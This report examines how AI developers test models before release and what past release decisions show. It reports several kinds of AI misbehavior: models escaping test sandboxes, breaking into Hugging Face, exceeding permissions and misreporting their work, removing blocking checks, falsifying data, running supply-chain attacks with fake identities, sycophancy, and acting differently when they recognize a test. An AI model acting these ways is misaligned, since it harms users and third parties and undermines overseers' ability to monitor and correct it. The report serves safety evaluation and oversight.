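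Anthropic's results for Opus 5.5 were mixed. The model gave harmless responses to single prompts slightly less often than Opus 5 did, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, its responses about biological weapons improved, but those about tracking and surveillance and about influence operations got worse. Anthropic judged its overall performance broadly comparable to Opus 5's and released the model.

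Developers also test the systems that watch for misuse. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard in which Claude assesses each conversation for misuse right after it responds. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger automated classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they leave out any harm that both systems missed.

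Because harmful conversations are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose that 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. The safeguard would catch about 780 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 13 false alarms for every harmful conversation it caught. If the developer blocked every flagged conversation, most of the people it blocked would have done nothing wrong. Self-assessment therefore also gives each conversation a priority score for human review. Zhang and colleagues report that since June self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, which is better evidence of its value than agreement with a classifier.

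A developer needs to test a model both with and without its safeguards. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks over many steps, without the additional safeguards it applies in production. Of the models Anthropic tested, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks, but it also refused malicious requests least often. A test like this estimates what people could do if they got past the outer safeguards. To measure how often people would get past them, and how many legitimate requests the safeguards would block, the developer has to test the whole product.

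The same choice affects scores for usefulness. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how independent testers scored Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards blocked some benchmark questions. Testers could count a refusal as a failure or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer instead. Some wanted a "pure" score for Fable's own ability, while others wanted a "practical" score that included refusals and substitutions. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that Opus 4.8 answered roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index. An insurer would want the practical score because its claims handlers would have to deal with the refusals.

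Testing without safeguards can be dangerous because a model may reach beyond the test environment. Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* that Anthropic made its test environments more secure after incidents of its own. It temporarily stopped many tests that gave models internet access and added real-time monitoring to web-search tests that still needed a connection. Limiting internet access makes testing safer but less realistic, because many customers will connect the model to the internet.

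### Alignment

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system cards describe tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorized requests from other agents.

For Astra, OpenAI also ran a much larger test, which simulated more than 54,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool. In simulations like this, the new model continues from a point in a recorded session. It may take a different action from the original model, such as opening another file, so a separate model makes up a plausible response from a snapshot of the code and the recorded tool calls. Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concluded from this and other tests that Astra was better aligned.

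The sample is large, but OpenAI's safety overview doesn't give the number of flags. If Sol had 2,000 and Astra 1,000, the difference would be very unlikely to be chance, but if the counts were 20 and 10, two equally well-behaved models would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. OpenAI also warns that its monitors can miss misbehavior and that its researchers' work may not resemble other people's. A model that behaves well while fixing OpenAI's code might behave differently when processing an insurer's claims.

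Anthropic's Siren test, described in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), tempts agents to break rules. An agent gets a routine task in one of 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something useful just outside. If it gets out, it lands in a second sandbox that is cut off from the real world. In more than 1,700 scenarios, recent Claude models got outside, tried to, or looked outside 21–32% of the time, but they rarely misused what they found. When the instructions described the sandbox and its rules, the rate fell to about 2% or less.

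The drop suggests that many of the violations came from unclear boundaries rather than a determination to break the rules. Because the rate depends so much on the instructions, any single figure for a model's alignment is hard to interpret. ETV Bharat reports rates of 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5, 12.7% for Mythos 5.1, and 0.6–1.6% for the newest models, but these evidently come from a different measure or different instructions, so they aren't comparable with the 21–32%. Anthropic had given the newer models extra training against breaking rules, so some of their improvement may come from practice on similar traps and might not carry over to less familiar situations.

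### How much a clean test can rule out

Suppose a model gets through a test without a single failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because the testers might have been lucky. If the failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the probability of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%:

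(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small values of *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the upper bound is about 3/*n*. With 3,000 trials and no failures, the bound is 0.1%. A service that handles 10 million requests a day could therefore fail up to 10,000 times a day and still be consistent with the test result.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this allows at 10 million requests |
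|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be much lower than the upper bound, but the test can't distinguish a model that never fails from one that fails once in 10,000 requests. The second model would complete 3,000 trials without a failure about 74% of the time, and it would fail about 1,000 times a day if it handled 10 million daily requests.

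As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. Tests of this size are large enough to find common problems but far too small to rule out rare ones, which matter most when a single failure could be catastrophic.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, and test prompts usually aren't. Suppose the 3,000 prompts are 30 scenarios, each reworded 100 times. If every version of a scenario gives the same result, the testers have only 30 independent trials and the upper bound rises to nearly 10%. If the results within a scenario are only partly correlated, the effective number of trials is roughly *n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*), where *n* is the number of prompts, *m* is the number of versions of each scenario and *r* is the correlation between their results. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces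 3,000 trials to about 275, which gives a bound of about 1.1%.

Rewording a test still helps, because a model's behavior can depend on the exact words. *Published safety prompts may create evaluation blind spots* describes an experiment with 200 rewordings of a well-known published test in which a model is under pressure to trade on inside information. It argues that publishing a safety prompt can raise the rate of violations on that prompt and make the scores less reliable. A developer that used only the published wording could therefore get a misleading result even from thousands of runs.

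The other assumption is that test prompts represent real ones. Attackers deliberately break this assumption by trying prompts until one works, then reusing or sharing it, so a prompt that would almost never appear in a random sample can become common within days. Ordinary use changes too. OpenAI points out that people use AI very differently than they did a few years ago, so old conversations may not reveal current failures.

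OpenAI took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, and had five of its models write new final replies. A judge model graded the replies for 19 kinds of undesirable behavior. OpenAI then compared the rates with those in production, which it could only estimate because nobody can read all of the real traffic and record every failure.

### When a model recognizes the test

Running more trials can help with small samples, but it doesn't help with evaluation awareness if the model behaves differently in all of them than it does in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), who work at OpenAI, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in real use. In the test, an agent working on a long task encounters a warning and has to decide whether to respect it. Hsu and Arnesen looked for comparable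 situations in production.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six models respected warnings less often in the test than in production, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6–23.5% of cases in production.

A model's belief about the purpose of the test mattered more. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% of the time when they guessed that it was about resisting prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page. A model that expects this attack may treat a genuine warning as a trick and ignore it, which would explain the lower success rate.

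These figures alone don't show that the guesses caused the behavior, because models that guess correctly might also be more careful in other ways. Hsu and Arnesen therefore tested how the agent's behavior changed with what they told it. Telling it only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Its success rate rose substantially when they told it the correct purpose and fell substantially when they told it the wrong one. This is good evidence that beliefs about the purpose can change behavior.

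The test cases matched real ones only approximately, though, and six models from one company are a small sample. A developer couldn't correct its scores by adding a fixed amount, because the gap for one model was more than three times the gap for another.

On other tests, awareness of being tested makes models look safer than they are. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk that FAR.AI published, describes an experiment in which researchers removed the parts of a model's reasoning that mentioned an evaluation. The model then behaved covertly more often. A model that can tell a test is about honesty may be more honest during it, and its developer would then underestimate the risk. OpenAI's study found the opposite bias in a test whose purpose was easy to mistake, so a developer can't assume that the error overstates the risk.

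OpenAI expects the problem to grow, because more capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and artificial obstacles. This also makes it harder to compare models over time, since a newer model's score on the same test may change because it recognizes the test more often.

### Single prompts and refusal rates

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) covers more ordinary ways a test can mislead. It gives recommendations based on the company's experience, including how to design the tests behind claims that a model is "safer than its predecessor".

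Anthropic criticizes tests that use a single prompt, because people often get harmful information from a model gradually. If a model had even a 1% chance of giving a harmful reply at each turn, independent of the other turns, about 9.6% of ten-turn conversations would contain at least one. A determined user would probably succeed more often, because they can adapt each message to the last reply.

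Anthropic recommends having one AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if any of its responses is inappropriate, so a model that gives dangerous instructions fails even if it refuses the next request.

Refusal rates have a simpler flaw, since a model can get a perfect score by refusing everything. Kumari gives Anthropic's example of a person who expresses suicidal thoughts and needs empathy and a way to reach human help. A model that refused to discuss the subject would score well without providing either. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. In cybersecurity, for example, a model should explain how to defend a system without giving instructions for attacking it.

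This kind of grading takes more judgement than counting refusals, and developers increasingly use AI models as judges. Anthropic warns that these judges can overlook harmful information, prefer longer answers or favor models from their own developer. A judge may also mark a response as safe because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. In August, Anthropic tested a model's ability to judge proposals for AI safety research, and the model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Judging research proposals differs from grading replies, but the result is a reason to check AI judges against human experts before relying on them.

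### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5 contains some evidence that tests with several turns find different problems than single prompts do. Longer conversations exposed regressions in surveillance and influence operations, whereas the decline on single prompts mainly concerned illegal substances. To show that longer tests also predict harm better, a developer would have to compare the test results with what happens in real use.

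*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes starting tests from real conversations, as OpenAI did in its Codex simulation for Astra. This should make the tests more representative and give the model fewer clues that it is being tested. The model may still notice if a simulated tool gives an inconsistent response. Developers also have fewer relevant conversations to draw on when customers use a new model for work they never gave the old one.

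OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and production directly. This would show which scores to distrust, though it wouldn't make the tests more realistic. However, a developer can measure the gap for a new model only once people are using it, so before release the developer has to assume the gap will be similar to that of earlier models. Internal use and a restricted release could provide some evidence of the gap sooner.

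OpenAI uses auditor agents to find failures too rare to show up in ordinary traffic. These agents are AI models given a lot of computing power to search for misbehavior. They change the task, see how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. The agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI validates findings that expose gaps in its fixed tests and then builds new tests from them.

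These audits find real faults, but they can't be used to estimate how common those faults are. Anthropic urges caution about failure rates from its own targeted searches because the researchers were looking for failures and adjusted the scenarios to particular models. A model with a lower rate may be safer, or the researchers may not have found the setup that would make it fail. An audit that finds no faults is encouraging, but the 3/*n* formula doesn't apply to it because the attempts are neither independent nor a random sample of real use.

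### Whether the new model is more useful

Developers usually begin with benchmarks. When OpenAI launched Astra, it reported results on OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well models carry out tasks on a computer. Astra scored 72.6% and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The times came from a simulation. OpenAI concluded that Astra was better and faster at using a computer.

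Experts can judge qualities that are hard to score automatically, such as whether a legal document is clear or a summary leaves out something important. Ideally, they compare the two models' work without knowing which model produced which. Experts are expensive, so these trials tend to be small. Experts may also disagree about borderline cases.

A developer can also compare models in real use by randomly sending some requests to the new model and the rest to the old one, then measuring how often users accept or correct the answers. Random assignment makes the comparison fair, but the developer must first consider the new model safe enough for those users. The results can also be misleading because users may prefer a pleasant answer that is wrong.

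The developer can instead replay past requests before release. OpenAI's system card for Astra includes a test of hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, on cases that users had flagged. Such a test can make a new model look better than it is. If the cases are all ones an older model got wrong, a new model with the same overall error rate would probably get some of them right, and the test would miss the new errors it makes on other requests.

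OpenAI and Anthropic publish many comparisons like these, but developers rarely publish a minimum score for release. One reason is that a model's usefulness also depends on price and speed. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Sol scored less than 0.5% below GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a programming benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI released both on the same day, and many customers could sensibly choose the lower-scoring one.

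A pass mark would also go out of date quickly as models improved, and it would embarrass a developer that wanted to release a model that scored just below it. Developers have a better excuse for leaving it out here than in safety, because a disappointed customer can keep using the old model while it remains available. The right mark depends on the work. An insurer might accept an assistant that fails one task in four if a claims handler can spot the failures quickly, but not if finding them takes as long as reading the whole claim.

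## What past release decisions show

The developers' policies leave them room not to act on test results. Six release decisions between April 2025 and October 2026 have enough public documentation to show what developers did when the evidence was mixed or bad. OpenAI made four of them, so the record is mostly about one company.

### GPT-4o flatters its users

OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy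 in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI came to release a sycophantic update. Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new version, and they seemed to like it. But some of the in-house experts who spend time talking to each new model thought its behavior "felt" slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because its test results were good, despite these experts' unease.

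The numbers were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and its A/B tests also use those ratings to measure performance. A model that has learned to please users will probably do well on such tests. OpenAI had also tested the update's changes separately. Each looked beneficial, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal that limited sycophancy.

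The system prompt may also have contributed. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the prompts from before and after the rollback and found wording that could have encouraged the flattery.

OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune that the company's specification for model behavior has a whole section against sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but mainly to track progress.

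After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce small updates. It hadn't announced the update it rolled back because it expected the change to be subtle, so a company whose staff relied on ChatGPT had no reason to check whether it had changed.

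### GPT-5.6 waits for the government

At the US government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 vetted partners on 26 June 2026. The government had cleared a wide release by 8 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *As OpenAI staggers GPT-5.6 rollout for government vetting, it may delay IPO* (2026), Altman reportedly told employees that a staggered release was the fastest way to a broad one, which he hoped would follow "a couple of weeks later". The request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy.

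Altman had good reason to cooperate. In April, Anthropic had shared Mythos, a model with advanced hacking skills, with selected partners instead of releasing it publicly. In June, the government cited national security and used an emergency export control directive to make Anthropic take Mythos and a companion model offline. SiliconANGLE thinks this confrontation set the precedent for GPT-5.6. After seeing a rival forced to withdraw two models, a developer would probably prefer a two-week delay to the risk of a recall.

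The clearance is weak evidence that GPT-5.6 was safe. When the preview began, it was unclear what the customer-by-customer vetting involved. If officials mainly judged who would use the model, they may have learned little about how it behaves. They may also have run demanding tests, but later buyers have no test results to review.

### How the Hugging Face break-in changed OpenAI's rules

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. The harm came from testing, before any release decision. OpenAI later tested the safeguards then used in its commercial products and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. If that is right, the agents were more dangerous inside the company than the same technology would have been when used by customers.

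This is awkward for a policy that puts its main checkpoint just before external release. OpenAI first paused some of the work in which models could run code or reach the internet. It then added stricter sandboxes, isolated networks and continuous security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine. It also built a monitoring system in which classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and tool use. The system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem.

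For Astra and similar models, OpenAI also added an alignment evaluation that can block a model before employees use it. Staff still test the model before release, but a badly behaved one should no longer reach the company's internal systems.

Another change is that OpenAI monitors Astra for unauthorized actions whenever customers use it with tools. OpenAI says this takes significant compute. The monitor can interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks that have no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task run through OpenAI's programming interface stops. An insurer that connected its claims assistant through that interface would need a plan for files the assistant leaves half finished.

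OpenAI has also begun to require stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, as part of its work on safety cases. IT之家 reports that the company expects this to slow its releases. It also reports that OpenAI concluded from the break-in that sandboxes alone can't contain highly capable models. On 20 September, a model in training got limited internet access, which supports this conclusion.

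The break-in also led to a new test. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added "honeypots", tempting targets in the surrounding infrastructure, to see whether a model would attack them instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests in a simulation, without letting its cyber safeguards intervene, so the 56% isn't an estimate of how Sol behaves for ordinary customers.

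Sol had been on general sale for almost two months when OpenAI published this result. OpenAI designed the test in response to the break-in, so the result wasn't available when OpenAI decided to release GPT-5.6 or when the government cleared the model. As with Anthropic's Siren test, Astra's perfect score may partly reflect the extra alignment training OpenAI added after the incident.

### GPT-6 Astra goes on sale at the Critical level

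On 7 August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra until it could meet stricter security controls. It designated the model Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September.

The evidence of danger was strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did far better than Sol on these too, and during the test it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested it on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

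OpenAI released Astra because it judged the safeguards sufficient. On a set of jailbreaks aimed at getting help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. The model failed to refuse about one request in twelve, which left the outer classifiers and account monitoring to catch those. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give more defenders access later through Daybreak Blue. On 5 November it released GPT‑6 Cyber, a model for security work.

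Alignment results also supported the release. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an OpenAI test of computer use in which misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8% with Sol to 3.4% with Astra. But OpenAI knew that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks undetected when told to try.

Some of the evidence that Astra behaves better is that the monitors flagged it less often. The monitors read its reasoning, so if Astra also reveals less there, part of that improvement could be only apparent. The honeypot test is less vulnerable to this problem because it measures what the model does.

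OpenAI didn't say in its announcements whether the chief executive approved the release himself or what the Safety Advisory Group recommended. The Critical rating delayed the work and restricted what most customers can do with the model, but it didn't stop the release.

### GPT-6.1 Astra stays inside

OpenAI planned to bring GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026, but in late September news came out that it wouldn't. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, relays a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet safety standards.

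Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model didn't stay reliably enough within its limits and permissions, according to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026). During one task, it tried to use a tool or service without proper permission. It was also more inclined to mislead people about what it had and hadn't done. S2P Mag's *OpenAI abandonne GPT-6.1 Astra* cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in some internal tests. S2P Mag adds that the model didn't necessarily intend to lie and may have failed to report its actions properly.

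OpenAI had designed GPT-6.1 Astra to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. A model that has learned to persist may treat permission limits as obstacles too and try to get round them, so this fault is hard to remove without losing some of the improvement. It would be particularly bad in a claims assistant that also failed to report what it had done. For example, the assistant might open a medical file it had no permission to read, then leave this out of its summary for the claims handler.

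OpenAI may use the underlying model as a starting point for further training. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two months later, and OpenAI tested it for the kinds of failure that had stopped GPT-6.1.

OpenAI may have made this decision because releasing a model with a known tendency to exceed its permissions would have been embarrassing at the time. News of the decision came just over a week after the 20 September incident, and OpenAI had also acknowledged improper interactions between its agents and the websites of US government bodies, including the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. It might have been more lenient in a quieter month. The public evidence can't settle this, because developers publish system cards with the models they release. GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't released, so outsiders have to rely on executives' statements and press reports.

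### Google and Meta

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 but withheld it from the public (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). The first phase of the rollout was for trusted cybersecurity defenders (Kanchwala, *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*, 2026). Google gave no general launch date but said that paying developers and subscribers to its most expensive plan would get access next.

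Developers, businesses, scientists and consumers had to wait 13 days for access, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced on 13 October in *Gemini 4 Argon*. Only paying consumers got access, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

Google kept testing the model during those two weeks, but the results that Digital Trends describes concern its usefulness. Google's engineers submitted over 35% more code with the help of AI agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. These results are good reasons to buy Argon, but they don't explain why Google considered it safe to sell by then. The restricted phase may have produced reassuring evidence about misuse, or it may have been a planned stage that would have ended in mid-October unless something went badly wrong. Google had named the next groups in advance, which slightly favors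 the second explanation.

Even less is public about Meta's delay. On 15 September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote on X that the company had delayed Muse by several months to focus on safety and security. He gave no original launch date or test results. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) calls Muse an advanced AI model, while Infobae's *Zuckerberg cree que cada empresa tiene "la responsabilidad para avanzar..."* (2026) calls it Meta's personal AI agent. This matters because an agent that acts on someone's accounts needs security work that a model alone doesn't.

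Zuckerberg cited the delay in reply to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had just called for the industry to slow down. Zuckerberg argued that each developer could set a safe pace by itself, as Meta had done without asking anyone else to go first. He thought that legal liability and customers' dislike of disobedient agents gave developers enough reason to be careful. His example would be more persuasive if Meta had published what it found and fixed during those months. The delay doesn't seem to have left Meta behind its competitors. By 13 October, Forlini (2026) was reporting in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that the company had caught up.

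### Whether practice has changed

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days for safety evaluations that had taken months for earlier models. By contrast, in 2026 OpenAI twice halted some of its training after security incidents, first for two weeks and then for 11 days. It also kept its largest run on hold until 28 August and abandoned a planned launch. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks that year, a decision the company said was independent of any safety incident.

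However, the 2025 report was about how long testers had with a model, while the 2026 announcements are about how long a company stopped work. OpenAI spent much of August securing its research systems, and it hasn't said how many of the 27 days before Astra's release its testers had with the final version. The holds don't show that the problem reported in 2025 has gone away, because a developer could hold a model back for a month and give its testers only the last three days. A short test isn't necessarily a poor one, though, since automated tests can now cover in days what people once did by hand.

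There is better evidence that OpenAI has changed which results can stop a release. In May 2025, it described its tests for deception as mostly a way to track progress. Sixteen months later, it held back a flagship model partly because the model was deceptive. OpenAI's account of its earlier process shows that deception probably would not have blocked a launch then, so more publicity can't explain the difference.

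Publicity may explain some of the rest. Meta's delay became widely known because Zuckerberg used it in an argument, and other companies may have delayed models in 2025 without announcing it. By the summer of 2026, developers had more to gain from announcing their caution because the government was reviewing models before release and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are sincere but that commercial considerations are also a major factor. Cheaper models that anyone can download are eroding the companies' advantage, and strict safety laws could help protect it. He was discussing legislation, and the argument explains release delays less well. Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that the best closed American models are just over four months ahead of these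 competitors, so a developer that delays a release by several weeks gives up a significant part of its lead.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a lawsuit in November, after all of these holds, alleging that OpenAI's culture puts growth and speed ahead of safety. No court has tested that allegation, but OpenAI's biggest changes did come after public failures. It added a sycophancy test after releasing a sycophantic model, and it built the honeypot test after its agents broke into another company. Each test should catch a repeat of the failure that prompted it. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI has become better at anticipating new kinds of failure, though GPT-6.1 Astra is an encouraging case because OpenAI found the fault before customers did.

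### The cases side by side

| Case | Dates | What the evidence showed | Who decided | Outcome by December 2026 | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 24–29 April 2025 | Good scores and user ratings, but uneasy expert testers | OpenAI | Released, then withdrawn within days | Quality of behavior |
| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 8 July 2026 | Little public detail from the government's review | OpenAI, at the US government's request | About 20 partners, then wide release | Government pressure |
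| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August to 3 September 2026 | Critical hacking ability; better alignment; harder to monitor | OpenAI | Released with limits on hacking; GPT-6 Cyber followed in November | Danger |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September 2026 | Exceeded its permissions and misreported its work | OpenAI | Withheld; GPT-6.2 Astra followed | Alignment |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September to 13 October 2026 | Reported safety concerns, without a public result that explains the wider release | Google | Selected users, then paying customers | Danger, as reported |
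| Muse | Delay of several months, described on 15 September 2026 | No results in Zuckerberg's post | Meta | Muse models at the frontier by October | Safety and security, by Meta's account |

These cases can't show how often a bad test result stops a release. That would require knowing about every bad result, including those a developer overrode without visible harm, and such decisions leave little public record. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and the April 2025 update has a detailed public history because it went wrong.

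The law will fill only part of this gap. Under California's SB 53, a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report for a model it quietly drops before release, so the most cautious decisions may remain the hardest to study.

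## What outside evaluators and audits have found

Almost all public information about these release decisions comes from the developers that made them. Outsiders provide three other kinds of evidence. Government institutes and private laboratories test models, usually shortly before release. A few evaluators have worked inside a developer, with access to its code and records. Researchers also score the developers' published policies, which they can do without anyone's permission.

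### What government testers receive

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks. OpenAI's agreements with both are voluntary (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model and the final launch candidates. The launch candidates matter more because further training can change the model's behavior after an early checkpoint.

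Outside teams can also apply their own methods, according to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*. For example, CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on websites for its user. CAISI studied the system's design during early access and attacked the product after its release. It found two security flaws that it first thought no attacker could exploit. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent itself, which worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computers the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites where they had logged in.

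In May 2026, Microsoft, Google and xAI agreed to let CAISI and AISI test their models before deployment, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. ITPro gives details only for Microsoft, which will develop adversarial tests with CAISI, including shared datasets and workflows. On 5 May, AISI announced that its work with Microsoft would cover dangerous capabilities, safeguards and research on society's resilience. ITPro mentions no commitment to wait for the results before releasing a model.

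A voluntary agreement doesn't give an institute the power to stop a launch. The institute's findings can still delay one if the developer takes them seriously or another part of the government acts on them. The US government delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6, but the public record doesn't tie that delay to a particular test result.

Testers often have little time. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra, and had high-volume access to its visible chain of thought on only two of them. OpenAI says AISI had limited time to test how well monitors can follow Astra's reasoning, but doesn't say how much. AISI couldn't complete the tests in which the model acts as an agent.

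Apollo found low rates of misbehavior in Astra but didn't consider them substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Apollo had so little time and Astra often recognized that it was in a test. Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. In a simulated research task, it falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm bad data would do. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing Apollo's conclusion in its own system card.

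### The UK institute's test of GPT-6 Astra

AISI also tested whether Astra would carry out a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people download and trust. It based the test on recent cases in which models had attacked real open-source projects. Astra had to solve hard cybersecurity challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models generated the responses to Astra's tool calls, so Astra couldn't reach any real system. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

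Astra carried out a complete attack in 29.2% of its runs, while Sol did so in only 6.3% and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

AISI's result reverses the ranking from OpenAI's honeypot test, in which Sol attacked tempting targets outside its task in more than half the runs and Astra never did. Both tests measure whether a model stuck on a hard hacking problem will attack something it shouldn't. OpenAI planted two targets near the task, while AISI simulated a much wider internet. OpenAI had warned that a clean result on two targets was limited evidence about other tasks, and AISI's result supports that warning. A buyer who saw only OpenAI's test would have concluded Astra was safer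 than Sol in this respect.

Astra misbehaved much less often when its instructions were clear. In the results that OpenAI published at launch, it misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (about 12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. The 12% is well below the later figure of 29.2%, but AISI was still running follow-up experiments at launch and may have changed the setup. Even 2 in 500 would be a worrying rate for an assistant that handles thousands of insurance claims, although AISI designed these situations to provoke misbehavior and ordinary claims work wouldn't resemble them much.

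Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

The main weakness of the test is that Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it recognized the targets as fake, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. But models in earlier incidents had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them, so a model that attacks only what it judges to be simulated could still attack real systems.

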